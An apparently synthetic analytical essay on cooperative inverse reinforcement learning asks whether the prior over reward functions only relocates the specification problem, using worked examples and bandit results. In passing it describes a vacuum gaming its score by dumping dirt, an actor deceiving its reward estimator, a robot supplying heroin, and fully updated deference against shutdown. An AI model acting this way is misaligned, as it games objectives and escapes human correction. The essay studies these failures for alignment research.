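# Whether a Prior over Reward Functions Only Moves the Specification Problem in Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning

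## The cooperative game and the prior it needs

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a machine that serves a person's goals without having a full statement of them at the start. The person and the machine play a game in which both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it, and the machine has to infer that from what the person does. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed the game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a formal definition of value alignment, the problem of getting an autonomous system to act on the values of the people around it. Later authors mostly call it an assistance game, and it is still in use. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) treats the two names as one framework.

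Before the machine has seen the person do anything, it needs a set of goals the person might have and a probability for each. These probabilities are the prior. Critics of CIRL hold that writing a good prior is as hard as writing down the goal, which is the task CIRL was meant to avoid. Whether they are right depends on what the prior does in the game.

### Why hand-written rewards fail

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a designer writes a reward function that assigns a number to each situation and action. An algorithm then searches for the behaviour with the highest total. The reward function is meant to represent what the designer wants, but the algorithm maximises the total even where the function fails to do so.

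Russell and Norvig (2010) give the standard example in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their textbook. A designer scores a robot vacuum cleaner by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. The robot can maximise that score by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it all on the floor and cleaning it up again. Russell and Norvig suggest a better measure, one point for every clean square at every time step, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise. But a robot that does a mediocre job all day and one that cleans energetically between long breaks can reach the same average cleanliness, so this measure can rank them equally even if the household prefers one.

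The dirt-dumping vacuum cleaner has not malfunctioned. In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) distinguishes such cases from ordinary malfunctions and argues that technical progress makes them worse, because a stronger optimiser exploits more of the gap between the written objective and the intended one, and people use stronger systems where errors do more harm. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls building systems around a fixed, known objective the "standard model" of AI. He expects it to become untenable in real applications because objectives are so hard to specify completely and correctly, a difficulty called the reward specification problem.

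### Learning the reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses the usual procedure of learning behaviour from a reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Given someone's performance of a task, the algorithm looks for a reward function that would make that performance optimal.

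This suggests a direct plan for alignment, which is to run IRL on a large database of human behaviour, such as the internet, to recover a reward function for human values, and then train an AI to maximise it. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a researcher's retrospective, describes this plan as a naive sketch from those years. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in the simple version, where a robot watches a person, learns the person's reward function and adopts it. The first is that a robot that watches people in the morning will learn that they want coffee and then want coffee itself. This is easy to fix by defining the robot's objective as reward *for the human*. The second, deeper flaw is that IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently, as if no robot were there, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it.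 A good teacher would show where the spare supplies are and explain what to do about a pot left on the hot plate, and a good pupil would ask about the button with the steam symbol, but standard IRL doesn't allow for this kind of teaching or questioning.

Many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, so behaviour seldom identifies just one. Some early IRL methods chose a single candidate by a rule of thumb. Bayesian methods keep all the candidates and weight them, which requires a prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that one well-known method has no explicit prior on rewards but sets one indirectly by treating all trajectories as equally likely beforehand. The prior over rewards therefore predates CIRL, because methods that infer goals from behaviour already needed some way to choose among the goals that fit.

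### The elements of the game

A CIRL game consists of the following elements, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write as a tuple ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩:

- **S**, the set of world states. A state s describes the world as both players see it and leaves out the person's goal.
- **A_H** and **A_R**, the actions open to the human and to the robot. The two sets can differ.
- **T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R)**, the transition distribution: the probability of each next state s′, given the current state and both actions.
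- **Θ**, the set of possible reward parameters, or hypothesis space. Each member θ picks out one reward function, and the true θ stays the same throughout the game.
- **R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)**, the shared reward: the number both players receive for a state and a pair of actions when θ is the true parameter.
- **P₀(s, θ)**, the initial distribution over starting states and reward parameters. The probabilities it gives to the members of Θ are the prior.
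- **γ**, the discount factor, between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its face value.

The game begins with a state and a parameter θ drawn from P₀. Only the human observes θ. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, see each other's action and receive the same reward. T then produces the next state. The robot cannot read θ directly from its rewards, because its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) takes past states and actions as input but not past rewards. The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach the robot, which is absent in plain IRL.

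The model assumes that both players know P₀, which lets the human as well as the robot compute what the robot currently believes about θ. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) keeps this assumption in its version of the model, where the human moves first at each step.

P₀ does more than set the robot's starting point. An optimal pair of policies is one that maximises

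E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, a_H,ₜ, a_R,ₜ; θ) ],

and the expectation E runs over the starting states and parameters that P₀ generates. The prior is therefore part of what "optimal" means. A pair of policies can serve people with an improbable θ badly and still be the best pair, provided it serves the probable ones well. And because the game draws the true θ from the very distribution the robot starts with, the robot's prior is correct by construction. A wrong prior cannot occur inside the formal game. It can occur in a kitchen or an office, where a designer has to write P₀ without access to any such draw.

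### Bayes' rule and what the designer supplies

The robot learns by Bayes' rule. When it sees the human take action a_H in state s, it revises the probability of each θ:

P(θ | s, a_H) = P(a_H | s, θ) · P(θ) / Σ_θ′ P(a_H | s, θ′) · P(θ′)

P(θ) is the prior, and P(a_H | s, θ) is the human model, the robot's assumption about how likely a person with parameter θ is to take action a_H in state s. The sum in the denominator only makes the new probabilities add up to one. The left side is the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next observation. Russell, interviewed in *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, compares the process to how we perceive everyday actions. When someone walks up to a cash machine, presses some buttons and takes the money, an onlooker sees a person getting cash, without thinking about the path of the arms and legs.

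A block-building task from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac shows the rule with numbers. A person wants one of two shapes, A or B. At a certain point, placing a block on the side is the only best move for A, but one of two equally good moves for B. Suppose the robot assumes the person is perfectly rational and picks at random among equally good moves. A block on the side then has probability 1 under A and 1/2 under B. If the robot began at even odds, it now gives A a probability of 2/3. If it began with only 1/4 on A, the same evidence and human model bring it to 2/5, and it still favours B.

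A designer who wants to build such a robot has to supply three things:

1. the hypothesis space Θ, together with the reward function that each θ stands for;
2. the prior, a probability for each member of Θ;
3. the human model.

Hadfield-Menell groups the same three under the name "population model". The hypothesis space can be tiny or enormous. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) count around ten or fewer reward parameters in several earlier small-scale studies. Their own game, in which an assistant helps a player build a house in a Minecraft-like world, has about 10⁴⁰⁰. Each θ is a complete block-by-block plan of the finished house.

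The human model does not appear in the tuple. In theory it comes from the solution. The optimal pair of policies includes one for the human, so the robot knows what each action means. But that pair is the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both actors in this way is infeasible in reality. The designer therefore has to guess how people choose actions. The common guess in Bayesian IRL makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the long-run reward the action leads to under θ and β measures how reliably the person picks good actions. At β = 0 the person acts at random and the robot learns nothing. As β grows without limit, the person becomes a perfect optimiser. Hadfield-Menell points out that even unlimited data cannot reveal a goal without an assumption about how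 goals produce behaviour, though it can reveal how the physical world works.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with a robot that helps a person make office supplies. There are two rounds. In the first the human acts and the robot watches; in the second the robot acts alone. Write (p, q) for p paperclips and q staples. The human can make two items, so the choices are (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each: (0, 90), (50, 50) or (90, 0). The hypothesis space Θ is the interval from 0 to 1, and the reward is

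R = θp + (1 − θ)q.

A person with θ = 1 cares only about paperclips, and a person with θ = 0 cares only about staples. The robot's prior is uniform, so every value of θ is equally likely.

For the human model, the example supposes a simple threshold policy. The person makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if θ lies from 1/3 to 2/3, and two paperclips above that. Now the robot sees (0, 2). Under this policy only people with θ below 1/3 ever make two staples, so Bayes' rule removes everything from 1/3 upwards and leaves the rest as it was. The posterior is uniform on [0, 1/3), with mean 1/6. Since the robot will learn nothing more before it acts, its best choice is the one that earns most at the mean, a result that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove for the general case. At θ = 1/6 a staple is worth five times as much as a paperclip, and the robot makes 90 staples. The same steps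 give its reply to each of the human's moves:

| Human makes | Posterior on θ | Mean θ | Expected reward of (0, 90) | of (50, 50) | of (90, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | uniform on [0, 1/3) | 1/6 | **75** | 50 | 15 |
| (1, 1) | uniform on [1/3, 2/3] | 1/2 | 45 | **50** | 45 |
| (2, 0) | uniform on (2/3, 1] | 5/6 | 15 | 50 | **75** |

The uniform prior hardly matters after (0, 2). Making 90 staples is the best choice whenever the mean of θ is below 4/9, and the human model has already ruled out all values except those below 1/3, so any prior that gave that range some probability would lead to the same choice. The prior does matter after (1, 1). Suppose it leaned towards staples, so that the mean within the middle range was 0.4 instead of 0.5. The human's single action is too coarse to correct that lean, so the robot would expect 54 from making only staples and 50 from the even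 split, and it would make 90 staples for someone who had just made one of each. If that person's true θ were 0.6, those staples would be worth 36 to them, against 50 for the even split.

When the example goes well, though, CIRL does what its inventors wanted. The robot makes staples for a person who prefers them, although nobody wrote that goal into it. Russell later expressed the same hope in three principles, which Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reproduces: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. The principles leave open what form the initial uncertainty should take; in CIRL, the prior specifies it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew on the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people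 who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure it is the purpose they really want. Their answer was to put no specific purpose into the machine, and to design machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along".

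## The argument that the prior only moves the problem

A machine that is to converge on the right purpose has to start from some set of candidate purposes, and a designer has to write that set. From this starting point critics reach what can go by the name of the relocation argument, which holds that CIRL moves the reward specification problem to a new place and leaves it as hard as before. It has three premises:

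1. A designer who builds a CIRL robot must supply a hypothesis space, a prior and a human model.
2. What the robot does depends on these ingredients, and watching people does not remove the dependence.
3. Supplying good ingredients takes the same knowledge of human values as writing a good reward function.

If all three premises are true, a designer who cannot write the reward cannot write the ingredients either, and CIRL does not help. The designer must supply the ingredients by the definition of the game, so the dispute is about the other two premises.

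The alignment researcher Rohin Shah made the argument briefly in a comment on a post by michaelcohen (2023), *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*. Shah was writing about a superintelligent AI that is uncertain of its utility function, which here serves as the reward function. He wrote that it seems hard to create a distribution over utility functions that is sure to give the true one more than trivial probability. It also seems hard to interpret observations correctly as evidence, because the probability of an observation given a utility function is "arbitrary and not a fact about the world". If both problems were somehow solved, Shah would be content to let the AI maximise expected utility, so he objects to the prior and the likelihoods rather than to how CIRL uses them.

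### A prior without evidence is a fixed reward

The argument has a mathematical core, which shows most clearly when the human does nothing informative. Fix a policy π for the robot, and write aₜ for the two players' actions at step t. The policy's expected total reward is

V(π) = Σ_θ P(θ) · E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ) ].

This is linear in the prior: each θ contributes its own expected total, multiplied by its probability. Now suppose that nothing the robot sees depends on θ. States and actions then follow the same distribution whichever θ is true, and the sum over θ can move inside the expectation:

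V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R̄(sₜ, aₜ) ], where R̄(s, a) = Σ_θ P(θ) · R(s, a; θ).

R̄ is an ordinary reward function, the average of all the candidates weighted by the prior, and it does not depend on θ. (For a continuous θ, an integral replaces the sum.) A robot that is uncertain among a million reward functions therefore has the same optimal policies as a robot given R̄ directly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a case of this, the rule that the office robot should act on the mean θ. michaelcohen's post applies the point to any Bayesian agent that expects no observation to change its beliefs, however uncertain it is.

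In the paperclips example, a robot with a uniform prior and a silent human expects a reward of 50 from making fifty of each item and 45 from making ninety of either one, so it makes fifty of each. A robot with θ fixed at 0.5 does the same. The designer who wrote the uniform prior, perhaps to avoid taking sides, has produced a robot that treats paperclips and staples as equally valuable.

The two robots behave differently once the human acts. If a person's true θ is 0.1 and they make two staples, the learner infers a mean of 1/6 and makes ninety staples, worth 0.9 × 90 = 81 to that person. The fixed robot makes fifty of each and earns 50. Averaged over every θ from 0 to 1, and assuming the human follows the threshold policy described earlier, the learner earns 66.7 in its round and the fixed robot earns 50. A robot that knew θ would earn 67.8, so observing a single coarse action gives the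 learner fifteen-sixteenths of the improvement that knowing θ would give.

The designers know equally little about the person in both cases and give the robot the same uniform prior, but the robot can expect to learn more from an active human than from a silent one. michaelcohen proposes measuring this by expected information gain, the average distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the robot's beliefs some steps ahead and its beliefs now. With the threshold policy, the human's move always cuts the range of θ to a third, so the expected gain is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. With a silent human it is zero. After the move, θ could still lie anywhere in the remaining third, but the robot will get no more evidence, so it acts as a robot with a fixed θ would.

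Russell expects a machine that is unsure of its goal to behave in new ways, including being easier to control and more willing to defer to people. The derivation narrows that claim, because uncertainty changes behaviour only while the robot expects evidence that bears on its choices, and that evidence may run out. michaelcohen wrote that expected information gain falls to zero "pretty fast" as an agent follows its own policy. Shah objected that the theorem behind this covers only the limit and gives no rate. michaelcohen conceded that it didn't show the rate, but he believed that the total gain over all time is finite. The same decline in expected information underlies the objection called fully updated deference, that a robot with nothing left to learn from people has no reason to let them switch it off.

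### What evidence can and cannot correct

Where evidence does arrive, Bayes' rule shows how far the prior goes on mattering. For two reward parameters θ₁ and θ₂, and a series of human actions,

log [P(θ₁ | data) / P(θ₂ | data)] = log [P(θ₁) / P(θ₂)] + Σₜ log [P(aₜ | sₜ, θ₁) / P(aₜ | sₜ, θ₂)].

The prior contributes a single constant to the comparison between θ₁ and θ₂, while the human model adds a term for every action. If people with θ₁ behave differently from people with θ₂, the sum of these terms keeps growing until it outweighs any finite constant. If they behave alike, every term is zero, and the comparison always depends on the prior alone. For example, if everyone with θ between 1/3 and 2/3 makes one paperclip and one staple, watching a person do so a hundred times tells the robot no more than watching once. The person's actions will therefore never correct a prior that leans towards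 staples within that range.

The premise that evidence does not remove the dependence is true, but it covers two different cases. Enough of the right evidence can correct a poor prior but not a poor human model, because the robot uses that model to interpret the evidence. Suppose a designer assumes that people make the less important item themselves and leave the important one to the robot. This assumption is not absurd, but it reverses the threshold policy. When the person makes two staples, the robot now makes ninety paperclips, and a person with θ = 0.1 gets 9 instead of 81. Over all values of θ, this robot averages 26.7, about half of what the fixed robot earns without learning anything, even though it has the same hypothesis space and uniform prior as the learner that earned 66.7.

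Less drastic errors also reduce reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran a simulation in which a human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of a task, and the robot then takes over from a random square, using the reward it has inferred. They varied how close to optimal the robot expects the human to be, which β sets in the common human model. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the true θ. Regret was lowest at intermediate values. At the low end the robot learns nothing, and at the high end many values of θ predict the same path. These losses arose even though the human was adapting the demonstration to teach the robot.

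*How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* concludes that a prior over preferences is "of little use", because nearly the whole problem lies in the rule for updating it. That rule rests on an assumption that connects behaviour to preferences, which the post calls a bridging law. The usual bridging law in CIRL is that people know their reward function and pursue it rationally, with some noise. The post rejects both assumptions. A truer law would be that people have an imperfect impression of what they want and are biased in pursuing it, but this is too vague for a machine to use until someone specifies the imperfections and biases. On this view, the designer needs a joint prior over pairs of a reward function and a way of acting on it, which would be harder to write than a list of probabilities for goals.

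The post also warns that a robot with the wrong bridging law might drug a person with heroin and then satisfy the resulting requests for more. Shah's reply shows that CIRL does have an advantage over a two-part design in which an estimator infers the reward by a fixed rule and an actor maximises whatever the estimator reports. Such an actor gains by misleading the estimator.

Suppose the robot in the office-supplies game can lock away the wire for paperclips before the human's turn, so that everybody makes two staples. An estimator that always infers θ below 1/3 from two staples will credit the actor with 75 for ninety staples every time. That is more than the 66.7 it would average by leaving the wire alone, although the staples are really worth only 45 on average. A CIRL robot whose model accounts for the lock gains nothing by using it. Everyone makes staples when there is no wire, so the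 action is equally probable under every θ and the robot's belief doesn't change. More generally, a Bayesian robot cannot expect its own learning to shift its estimate in a chosen direction. In the ordinary game, the mean of θ moves to 1/6, 1/2 or 5/6, each with probability 1/3, and the average of these is the original 1/2.

This protects against deliberate steering but not against honest error. Shah grants that a CIRL robot with a wrong model of the human might give someone heroin to find out whether they like it, conclude that they love it, and supply more. The post's author answers that a robot able to predict the later requests wouldn't need to run the test, because its bridging law already counts those requests as what the person wants. In both accounts, the harm comes from an assumption a designer wrote.

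### Whether the ingredients take the same knowledge

The argument depends mainly on the premise that good ingredients require the same knowledge as a good reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute misalignment in AI entirely to missing information, because designers who could characterise the correct reward function could simply program it in. The question is then whether the ingredients require the information that designers lack.

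In the office example, the designer need not know whether this person prefers staples, which a hand-written θ would require. But the designer does have to know that only paperclips and staples matter, that their values add linearly, that nobody wants fewer of either, and how people with different preferences choose what to make. The robot learns about the particular person from evidence, while the designer must still supply the facts about people in general. This works well for office supplies, because the general facts are easy to specify and the person's preference is something the designer can't know in advance. For everything a person might care about, though, specifying the general facts could be most of the difficulty.

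A critic can add that the ingredients, once chosen, determine a mean reward for every possible history of human behaviour, and that the robot acts as though someone had written those means down beforehand. In the paperclips example, the list has three entries. A staple is worth five times as much as a paperclip after two staples, the same after one of each, and a fifth as much after two paperclips. A designer could type in this list and not use probabilities at all. On this view, a CIRL robot also has a fixed objective, which takes the human's behaviour as an input.

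The rewriting is correct, but it doesn't establish that the two tasks are equally hard. The list is trivial to write when there are three possible actions. Nobody could write it for the house-building game, which has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, but a program can generate the plans and compute the updates from a much shorter description. This doesn't show that such a description exists for human values in general. One candidate is a universal prior, which spreads probability over every computable reward function. The designer then doesn't have to list goals, but still has to supply a human model.

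The argument also depends on how good the ingredients have to be. michaelcohen wasn't convinced that interpreting evidence is prohibitively difficult, but he thought the agent must already have a good grasp of the true utility function by the time it stops gaining much information. He suggested that this might amount to being able to identify the optimal policy. Shah thought that too strong, since a household robot that never works out the best cleaning schedule is fine if it cleans fairly regularly. Shah's standard is more forgiving than the one the relocation argument usually assumes, but it suits a household robot better than the superintelligence his objections were about.

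### Three readings of the conclusion

The claim that the prior only moves the problem has versions of quite different strength. A weak version says that the designer still has some specification to do. This follows from the definition of a CIRL game, and Shah, who defends CIRL against the charge that it rigs its own learning, clearly accepts it.

On the middle reading, the remaining specification is as hard as writing the reward. Testing this would require comparing the two jobs on the same task: how much a designer must know for each, how wrong each can be before the outcome becomes unacceptable, and whether a designer can obtain a prior or a human model from data in a way that someone writing a reward by hand cannot. The office example counts against this reading for small problems with a known structure. It has little bearing on large problems, because the designer in the example did not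 have to work out the structure.

In its strong form, the argument is that CIRL gains nothing. This is false as a claim about every case, since the learner earned 66.7 where the fixed mean reward earned 50. But most of that gain comes from learning from behaviour in general and needs no cooperative game. If the human makes whichever item they prefer, as standard IRL assumes, a robot that expects this averages 67.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute the optimal pair of policies, in which the human makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, and the robot's average rises to just under 67.8. The advantage of teaching is therefore small on average in this game, but a person with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 of their own reward by not making two staples and gains 4.1 from the robot's better-informed reply.

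A defender of the strong reading will answer that all these robots had a correct prior and a correct human model, which no designer can count on. The strong reading then becomes a claim about practice, that a CIRL robot with a prior and human model people can actually write does no better than a robot with the reward function they would otherwise have written. If so, CIRL would have failed as a way of building machines, though it might still be worth having as a precise statement of the alignment problem. The average of 26.7 with the reversed human model shows that learning can do worse than not learning. How often that happens depends on how large the errors in the prior and human model are and where they fall. The mildest case is a prior that includes the true reward but gives it too little probability.

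## A prior that gives the true reward too little weight

A robot can have the true reward parameter in its prior and still think it very improbable. How long that error lasts depends on the evidence. Write θ* for the true parameter and θ′ for its only rival. Each human action multiplies the odds of θ* by the ratio of its probability under θ* to its probability under θ′. If this ratio is always r, then

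odds after n actions = rⁿ × prior odds,

and the robot comes to think θ* the likelier of the two once

n > log(prior odds against θ*) / log r.

Suppose each human action favours the true reward function 3 to 1, and the prior odds on that function are 1 to 999. After six actions the odds are 729 to 999, and after seven they are 2,187 to 999, so the robot considers the true reward function more likely than not. If the prior odds are one to a million, the robot needs 13 actions, because 3¹² is 531,441 and 3¹³ is 1,594,323. The robot therefore needs six more observations when the prior odds are about a thousand times lower.

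People are less regular than this. Suppose a person with θ* makes some telling move three times in four, and a person with θ′ makes it once in four. Each telling move multiplies the odds by 3, and any other move divides them by 3. To pass even odds from 1 to 999, the robot must see seven more telling moves than other moves, which takes 14 actions on average. Starting from odds of one to a million, it takes 26. Noise has doubled the number of actions needed, but that number still grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds.

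Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, prove a result of this kind for a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is true and learns from whether each customer buys. If the two curves predict clearly different chances of a sale at every price the seller charges, the expected probability the seller assigns to the false curve shrinks exponentially with the number of customers.

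This is the best reply to the middle reading of the relocation argument, on which writing a prior is as hard as writing the reward. A hand-written reward function amounts to a prior with all its probability on one θ, so no observed behaviour can change it. If a designer writes θ = 0.9 for an office worker whose true θ is 0.1, that mistake is permanent. A prior that gives the true θ a thousand times too little probability can be corrected with seven extra observations. Writing a prior may take the same kind of knowledge as writing a reward, but observation can correct far larger errors in a prior.

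The reply also extends to enormous hypothesis spaces. A uniform prior over the 10⁴⁰⁰ or so plans in the house-building game gives the true plan almost no probability, but if each action favoured that plan 3 to 1 over every other, about 840 actions would be enough to offset the prior. A real block placement can't favour one plan over every other, because it fits every plan that includes the block. The figure only illustrates that the number of actions needed grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of plans.

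The ratio r matters more than the prior odds. If each observation favours the truth only 1.1 to 1, a robot that starts from 1 to 999 needs 73 of them before the odds favour the truth. Facial expressions are weak evidence of this kind. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi, with pay that depended on the taxi's earnings. The taxi earned 6 for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. Six of the researchers then watched the recordings, with the objects disguised, and tried to rank the three by value from the viewers' faces. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.209 with the true one, where guessing would give 0 and a perfect ranking 1. Only one of the six did significantly better than chance after a correction for multiple tests.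 Cui and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict rewards from such reactions. In a first live test, an agent used a viewer's face to update its beliefs about the reward function and improved its policy during the task.

### One observation before the robot acts

While the evidence accumulates, the robot acts on the wrong belief. Waiting for seven observations does little harm if the robot's mistakes are small and the person can correct them. But if the robot throws away a box of family letters in that time, it can't recover them when it later learns that their owner wanted them.

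The block-building task of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac gives the robot only one informative observation. Two blocks are already stacked, the person adds a third, and the robot adds the fourth. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

Let b be the robot's prior probability for A. A literal robot assumes that the person builds as if alone, and on that assumption a block at the side is at most twice as likely under A as under B. The robot's belief in A after that move therefore cannot exceed

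2b / (1 + b),

however rational it assumes the person to be. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an inference ceiling. It appears whenever the good moves for one goal are also good moves for another. If the true goal has k good moves, all of them among the rival's m, the ceiling is mb / [mb + k(1 − b)].

The robot builds A only if its belief in A is above 1/2, and the ceiling on that belief reaches 1/2 at b = 1/3. Below that value, the person cannot get shape A. If they place their block at the side, the robot puts its own on top, and if they place theirs on top, the robot puts its own at the side, so the result is B either way. This limit follows from the log-odds rule with r = 2 and n = 1, since the person has only one move. Ten such moves would overcome prior odds of 1 to 999.

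A pragmatic robot avoids the trap by assuming that the person chooses a move with the robot's reply in mind. It works through the following steps:

1. It imagines a literal robot that usually picks the better reply but sometimes slips.
2. It works out what a person would do who was dealing with that literal robot. A person who wants A puts the block at the side. A person who wants B could use either position if building alone, but now does slightly better by putting it on top. After a top block, the literal robot sees a wide gap in value between its two replies and seldom slips. After a side block, its belief in A has risen a little, the gap is narrower, and it slips more often.
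3. It therefore takes a side block as a sign of A and a top block as a sign of B.

As the person's assumed rationality grows without limit, the pragmatic robot's belief in A after a side block approaches 1 for any nonzero prior. The person can then get either shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe the pragmatic robot as corrigible from any starting belief and the literal robot as incorrigible in the short term.

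The assumption of near-perfect rationality matters a great deal here because the person who wants B has so little reason to prefer the top. When b = 0.01 and the literal robot's rationality parameter β is 1, the paper's formulas make the top position worth only 0.017 points more than the side to someone who wants B. For a side block to raise the pragmatic robot's belief in A above 1/2, the robot has to assume that the person's β is about 270. A person with a β of 5 already picks the better of two moves more than 99 per cent of the time when they differ by a whole point. When b is below 1/3, the β required of the person also grows exponentially with the β of the imagined literal robot. If that robot never made mistakes, the person who wants B would have no reason to prefer either position.

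This strategy is guaranteed to be optimal in games that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call action-separable. In these games, each goal has at least one best teaching move that no other goal shares. That move and the robot's best reply must also earn as much as the person and robot could have earned if the robot had known the goal from the start. One round of this reasoning then gives an optimal pair of strategies for the whole game, because the robot's uncertainty disappears after one move. The paperclips game does not qualify because its infinitely many values of θ have to share three moves, and signalling slightly reduces some people's own reward.

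Their algorithm, Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response, tests for this condition and solves the game if it holds. It computes how a person would act alone, what a literal robot would infer from each possible move, and how that robot would reply. From these it finds the best teaching moves for every goal. If two goals share a move, or a move falls short of the full-information value, the algorithm reports that the game isn't action-separable. Otherwise it returns a list matching goals to moves, in which the robot looks up the move it has seen. The run time is O(|Θ| · |A_H| · |A_R|), the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions, which is comparable to solving the game with the goal known.

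That is fast, but no two goals can share a move, so the person needs at least as many distinct moves as there are goals. A task with two shapes and two positions meets this condition, while in the house-building game, no single move could identify one of 10⁴⁰⁰ plans. With partial signals, a move fits several goals and the robot needs more than one step. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave this case to later work. In their test, they compute the robot's beliefs in the two-shape task over a range of priors and levels of rationality.

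The pragmatic robot only partly answers the relocation argument. It makes the prior nearly irrelevant after one observation, which the log-odds calculation can't guarantee, because it draws a much stronger conclusion from the same move. But that conclusion depends on the human model, which the designer still has to get right. A person who wants B and places blocks without thinking about the robot will mislead it half the time.

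### When the robot decides whether to ask

In these examples, the evidence comes from things people do anyway. But often the robot has to ask, or try something and see how the person reacts, and it uses its prior to decide whether doing so is worthwhile.

Suppose a robot clearing out an attic finds some letters. It assigns probability 0.001 to the owner wanting them, in which case throwing them away would reduce the reward by 100. Asking takes up the owner's time, which reduces the reward by 1. A perfect answer would raise the robot's expected reward by at most 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, so it throws the letters away without asking. It would have asked only if it had assigned a probability above 0.01.

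If the prior is right, this is sensible, because questioning a thousand owners would lose 1,000 to prevent a single loss of 100. If the prior is wrong and most owners do want their letters, the robot makes the same calculation and loses 100 nearly every time. As long as nobody complains, it receives no evidence of the mistake, so n stays at zero and the log-odds rule doesn't help.

The robot has more reason to ask when the same choice will come up again, because one answer serves for every later occasion. The answer is then worth at most 0.1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This is more than 1 when γ is above 0.9, so a sufficiently patient robot asks. But if the robot had given the owner's wish a probability of one in a million, γ would have to be above 0.9999 for it to ask.

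Economists and statisticians have studied this kind of failure, which they call incomplete learning, since the 1970s. Their usual model is the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several actions with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the one it chose. A CIRL robot sees human behaviour instead of rewards, but it faces the same difficulty whenever its choice determines what it observes. Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that a seller who follows an optimal policy may never learn the true demand. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, extended the result to discounted bandit problems more generally. Discounting is essential to their theorem. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey, contrasts it with Kelly's 1981 proof that learning is complete under the corresponding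 rule without discounting.

Loertscher and McLennan (2020), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, list several reasons why an agent might stop experimenting. One applies to the attic example: when the available actions are separate options rather than points on a continuous scale, every experiment may give up at least some fixed amount of expected reward. They also show that an agent can get stuck even when its experiments can be arbitrarily small. Near certain beliefs, the action that looks best reveals almost nothing, so each observation moves the belief less than the one before. They prove that these learning traps persist even for agents who value information because they put a small positive weight on the future.

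Harrison and colleagues calculate how often this happens for the seller with two possible demand curves. In their linear example, the chance of a sale at price p is 1.4 − 0.9p under curve 0 and 0.8 − 0.3p under curve 1. The best price is 0.78 if curve 0 is true and 1.33 if curve 1 is. At a price of 1, both curves predict a sale half the time, so customers' decisions don't help the seller learn which curve is true. A seller who always charges the price that looks best for the next customer will charge 1 when they assign a probability of 2/3 to curve 1.

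They prove that the seller's belief can approach 2/3 but never cross it. If curve 1 is true and the seller starts with any belief below 2/3, the belief settles at 2/3 and the seller never finds out. A good prior isn't complete protection either. For a starting belief q₀ above 2/3, their method gives the probability of ending at 2/3 when curve 1 is true as

2(1 − q₀) / q₀.

A seller who begins with a belief of 0.9 in the true curve therefore still gets stuck with probability 2/9. In simulations that began from even odds, by the 500th customer the seller had lost as much profit as about 27 perfectly priced customers would bring, and the loss kept growing in proportion to the number of customers. But with a pair of S-shaped curves, the price that looked best jumped from one side of the uninformative price to the other, and the seller always learned which curve was true. Whether the seller escapes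 therefore depends on the curves as well as the prior.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, give a general test for whether a greedy learner, which always takes the action that looks best on the data so far, can fail permanently. The test applies to problems with a finite set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. The learner can fail this way exactly when there is a decoy, which is a false reward function that correctly predicts the reward of its own best action when a different action would earn more. Suppose tea is worth 5 to someone and coffee 8, but the robot believes that tea is worth 5 and coffee 3. It serves tea every morning, sees the satisfaction it expected, and never tries coffee.

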